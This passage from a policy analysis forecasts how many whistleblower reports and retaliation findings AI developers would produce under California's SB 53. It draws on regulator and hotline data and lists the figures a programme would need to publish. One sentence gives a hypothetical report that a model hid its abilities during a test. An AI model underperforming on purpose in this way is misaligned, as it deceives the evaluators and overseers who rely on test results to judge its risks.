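A high rate of internal reports isn't necessarily bad news. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from a provider of internal reporting systems. Companies whose staff used the systems more had fewer and smaller government fines, according to Internal Auditor. A summary of the research, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and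 Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018), took a larger number of reports as a sign that managers were trying to deal with problems early. Well-run companies may have both more reports and fewer fines, so the association does not prove that encouraging reports prevents fines, but it is still a good reason not to rank AI developers by how few concerns their staff raise.

### The basic forecast

The table applies three confirmation rates. The FAA found a violation in 11% of the reports it received from 2018 to 2022, the NRC substantiates about 22% of reactor concerns, and the median organisation in NAVEX's data substantiated 44% of its reports. Confirmation means something different in each case, so the three columns show a range of possible programmes, not the uncertainty about one programme.

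| Group and rate | Reports per year | Confirmed at 11% | Confirmed at 22% | Confirmed at 44% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 20,000 staff, nuclear rate | 60 | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| All 20,000 staff, hotline rate | 330 | 36 | 73 | 145 |
| 1,000 safety staff, nuclear rate | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 safety staff, hotline rate | 17 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The nuclear rows estimate how many reports a regulator would receive, and the hotline rows estimate how many would go to the companies' own channels. The third row is relevant to California's summary, which is limited to covered employees. At the rate of 10 per 1,000 for larger organisations, the hotline figures fall to 200 for all staff and 10 for safety staff.

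The third row may be too low, because it uses the reporting rate of the average nuclear worker for safety staff, and that average includes people who work away from the reactor. People who test models for dangerous abilities will see more to report than people in sales. If safety staff reported three times as often as the average nuclear worker, the Attorney General could expect nine reports a year instead of three.

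### A new law, a scandal, a reward and a repeat filer

The basic forecast is for an established programme, and a new one may start slowly. The seven laws that Congress added to OSHA's list between 2010 and 2021 led to 43 retaliation cases in their first fiscal years, about 30% of the 143 in their third. Some of those first years were incomplete, and retaliation complaints aren't the same as safety reports. Still, 30% of the basic forecast is a reasonable estimate for a slow first year, although the SEC's programme started much faster.

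Each row of the next table changes one assumption at a time, using the nuclear rate.

| Assumption | All staff | Safety staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Established programme, ordinary year | 60 | 3 |
| First year of a new law (30%) | 18 | 1 |
| Year of a public scandal (six times as many reports) | 360 | 18 |
| Larger reward (7% more reports) | 64 | 3 |
| One person also files every week (52 more reports) | 112 | 55 |

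The scandal effect is based on Boeing's internal channel, where reports rose about sixfold after the door-plug accident. Applying the FAA's 28-fold rise to the nuclear rate would give 1,680 reports a year, or one for every 12 people in the industry, which isn't credible. Even at the height of the surge, the FAA received reports about Boeing at a yearly rate of about 1.8 per 1,000 employees, less than the ordinary nuclear rate used here.

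The estimate of the reward effect comes from Dey and colleagues' study of qui tam suits. The study measured the effect of increasing an existing reward, so introducing a reward could have a larger effect. The effect would also depend on the size of the penalties. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so under the SEC's threshold a whistleblower would receive nothing for reporting a single violation. Without the threshold, the SEC's top rate of 30% would give the whistleblower at most $300,000, which is small compared with the equity that some AI employees hold.

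A repeat filer like the two at the SEC would distort the figures more than a reward would. If one person sends a useless report every week to a programme that would otherwise receive 60 reports a year and confirm 13, the confirmed share falls from 22% to 12%, even though the number confirmed is still 13. California's definition of a covered employee should keep most such people out of its summary, but New York's portal has no similar filter.

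### Retaliation findings

Public figures on merit findings at AI developers will probably exist only if Congress passes the pending federal bill. The chance that they would include at least one finding is:

1 − (1 − m)^n

Here m is the share of decided complaints that end in a merit finding, and n is the number of decided complaints. If m is 1.1%, the recent Sarbanes-Oxley rate, each complaint has a 98.9% chance of ending without a merit finding. The chance that 20 complaints all end that way is 0.989^20, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of at least one merit finding. The table shows the same calculation for each of the three laws at two rates.

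| Law | Merit share, 2018–23 | Chance of a finding in 20 | Merit share, 2005–23 | Chance of a finding in 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 1.1% | 20% | 1.2% | 21% |
| Nuclear | 1.3% | 22% | 2.2% | 36% |
| Aviation | 2.7% | 42% | 3.7% | 53% |

In five of the six cases, no finding is the more likely result. The exception uses the long-run aviation rate, which is considerably higher because of one unusual year, 2009. The formula treats complaints as independent. If five colleagues complain about the same round of dismissals, their cases will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of no findings is higher than the formula gives.

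Zero findings of retaliation would therefore be very weak evidence that AI companies don't retaliate. If findings came at the recent Sarbanes-Oxley rate, the chance of at least one would reach 50% after about 62 decisions. It would take about 266 decisions for the chance of seeing none to fall below 5%.

Twenty decisions could take years to accumulate. OSHA opened between 13 and 53 nuclear cases in each of the years tabulated earlier, in an industry of about 100,000 workers. At the same rates, 20,000 AI workers would produce roughly 3 to 11 cases a year, so reaching 20 would take about two to eight years. If the law covered only the 1,000 safety staff, reaching 20 would take at least 38 years.

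Settlements would give a much earlier signal than merit findings. About 21% of recent Sarbanes-Oxley decisions ended in a settlement or a merit finding. At that rate, 20 complaints should produce about four such outcomes, with a 99% chance of at least one. A table showing four settlements and no merit findings would be normal.

Companies confirm retaliation more often than OSHA does. In NAVEX's data, organisations substantiated 16% of internal reports of retaliation in 2025, down two percentage points from the year before. Some of the difference must come from the kinds of cases each handles. A company can quickly admit that a supervisor gave someone worse shifts, while in the cases that reach OSHA, the company often denies everything. Still, if AI developers published their own figures, zero confirmed cases of retaliation would be more surprising there than in OSHA's tables.

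### How AI developers differ from the older industries

The rates above come from older industries, and AI developers differ from them in ways that push the estimate in both directions.

The small number of employers should reduce reports, because people who fall out with their managers have fewer other places to work. Someone who tests AI models for dangerous abilities has only a few comparable employers, while a reactor technician can apply to more than 50 other sites. Having few employers should also make the total vary more from year to year. Anthropic alone has over a quarter of the assumed workforce, so one bad episode there could change the count for the whole industry.

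Small teams make reporters easy to identify, which also reduces reports. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) gives that arm's average workforce as 110. If three people there knew about a test result, a regulator could hardly ask the company about it without exposing them to suspicion. But a worker who suffered retaliation would find it easier to prove that the company knew or suspected she had made the report.

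Equity gives employees a strong reason to stay quiet, at least for the first few years. Kokotajlo risked equity he had already earned, and a dismissed employee usually loses any unvested equity. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than their exercise price at the end of June 2026, of which $50 billion had vested and could be exercised. The remaining $48 billion would average about $9 million per employee, but it is certainly not divided equally, and the filing doesn't show who holds it.

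Anthropic's filing also restricts when employees can sell their shares. Some holders may transfer up to 10% of their securities on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. People who have sold enough to be financially secure have less to lose by speaking out. Equity may therefore delay some reports rather than prevent them. Reports could rise a year or two after a company lists its shares, mostly from people who have left.

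Immigration rules also lower the estimate. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B, a common skilled-worker visa, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Developers don't appear to publish how many of their safety staff depend on such visas, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect should be smaller for anonymous reports than for lawsuits.

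Unclear legal duties will probably lead to more reports that fall outside a regulator's remit, because workers can't easily tell what the law covers. They will probably also reduce the share of reports that a regulator can confirm. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that SB 53 doesn't define "discover", although the deadline for reporting an incident depends on when the company discovers it. An employee could report that her company waited a month to report an incident, and the company could reply that it only "discovered" the incident last week. Her report would be harder to confirm than a report of a missing signature at a nuclear plant.

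Public interest in AI should raise the number of reports. After the New York Attorney General's appeal to AI workers, company lawyers writing for Mondaq predicted more whistleblowing. But public interest will also attract reports from people who have used a chatbot and never worked for a developer. A programme that accepts reports from anyone is therefore likely to receive more reports and confirm a smaller share of them.

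A regulator's lack of technical skill would reduce the share of reports confirmed and lengthen the wait, though it would not change the number of reports at first. A state lawyer who receives a claim that a model hid its abilities during a test needs someone who can read the test logs, and may also need access to the model. California has some developer filings to compare with such a claim. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, and any frontier developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the first few reporters hear nothing for a year, their colleagues may decide not to report.

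Fast growth should reduce reports too, especially internal ones. Stubben and Welch, quoted in Internal Auditor, found that companies used their internal reporting systems less if they were growing rapidly or had weak governance and controls. Judging by Anthropic's headcounts, at least 82% of its employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. People a few months into a job may not know what normal practice is or whom to tell when someone departs from it.

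AI developers also increasingly use their own models for work that people might otherwise have witnessed. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the company uses it to automate evaluations and safety audits. If a model runs a hundred tests and one person reads a summary, a company could do far more risky work without adding to the number of people who could report it.

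Most of these differences reduce reports from current safety staff, while public interest mainly increases reports from everyone else. Allowing only for the start-up year, the estimate for California's first summary is about one report from a covered employee. The Hugging Face attack also happened in 2026, and a sixfold increase in reports after a scandal would raise the estimate to about five. A sensible forecast is between none and five, with the lower half of that range more likely because of the obstacles above. If reports arrive independently and the expected total is one, there is a 40% chance of none. The chance of more than ten is about 2% even if the scandal had its full effect. Such a result would suggest that the covered group is larger than 1,000, or that its members are much more willing to report than nuclear workers.

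Reports to New York's portal are much harder to forecast, because anyone who knows of misconduct can use it, so there is no clear population to multiply by a rate.

### Figures that would test the forecast

The total number of reports alone would not show which assumption was wrong. A programme that received three reports might have 1,000 eligible workers who report at the nuclear rate, or 300 who report at more than three times that rate. The next table lists the figures an AI programme would have to publish and why each is needed.

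| Figure to publish | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Average number of eligible workers in the year | Whether 20,000 and 1,000 are close |
| Reports received, and the number of different people who sent them | The rate per 1,000 workers and the effect of repeat filers |
| Reports from current staff, former staff, contractors, companies and the public | Whether the count measures whistleblowing or something else |
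| Outcomes by the year a report arrived: outside the remit, still open, not confirmed, confirmed at least in part | The confirmation rate, without the distortion from backlogs |
| Action taken, in grades from a letter to a penalty | What the regulator means by "acted on" |
| Retaliation complaints received, decided, upheld, settled, withdrawn and moved to court | The value of m, and how much settlement hides |
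| Median time to a first decision and to closure | Whether staff can handle technical reports |
| Each large developer's internal reports and the share it substantiated | The hotline rate, and how many concerns stay inside the company |

The first figure, the number of covered employees, should be the easiest to collect. Developers that meet SB 53's notice duty by writing to each covered employee already have a list, and the Attorney General could ask all developers for a count. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a low number of reports means that few employees are covered or that covered employees seldom report.

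To protect confidentiality, the programme could combine the figures for all developers, replace small counts with "fewer than five", and give breakdowns only for three-year periods. The programme could still publish the total and the number of eligible workers every year, because those figures would rarely identify anybody.

The figures also need to appear promptly. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) described the SEC's results on 25 November, eight weeks after the fiscal year ended, but OSHA's newest outcomes for each law are still those for fiscal 2023. With a similar delay, AI results for 2027 would not be published until at least 2030, and by then the developers might have several times as many staff if they keep growing at their recent pace.
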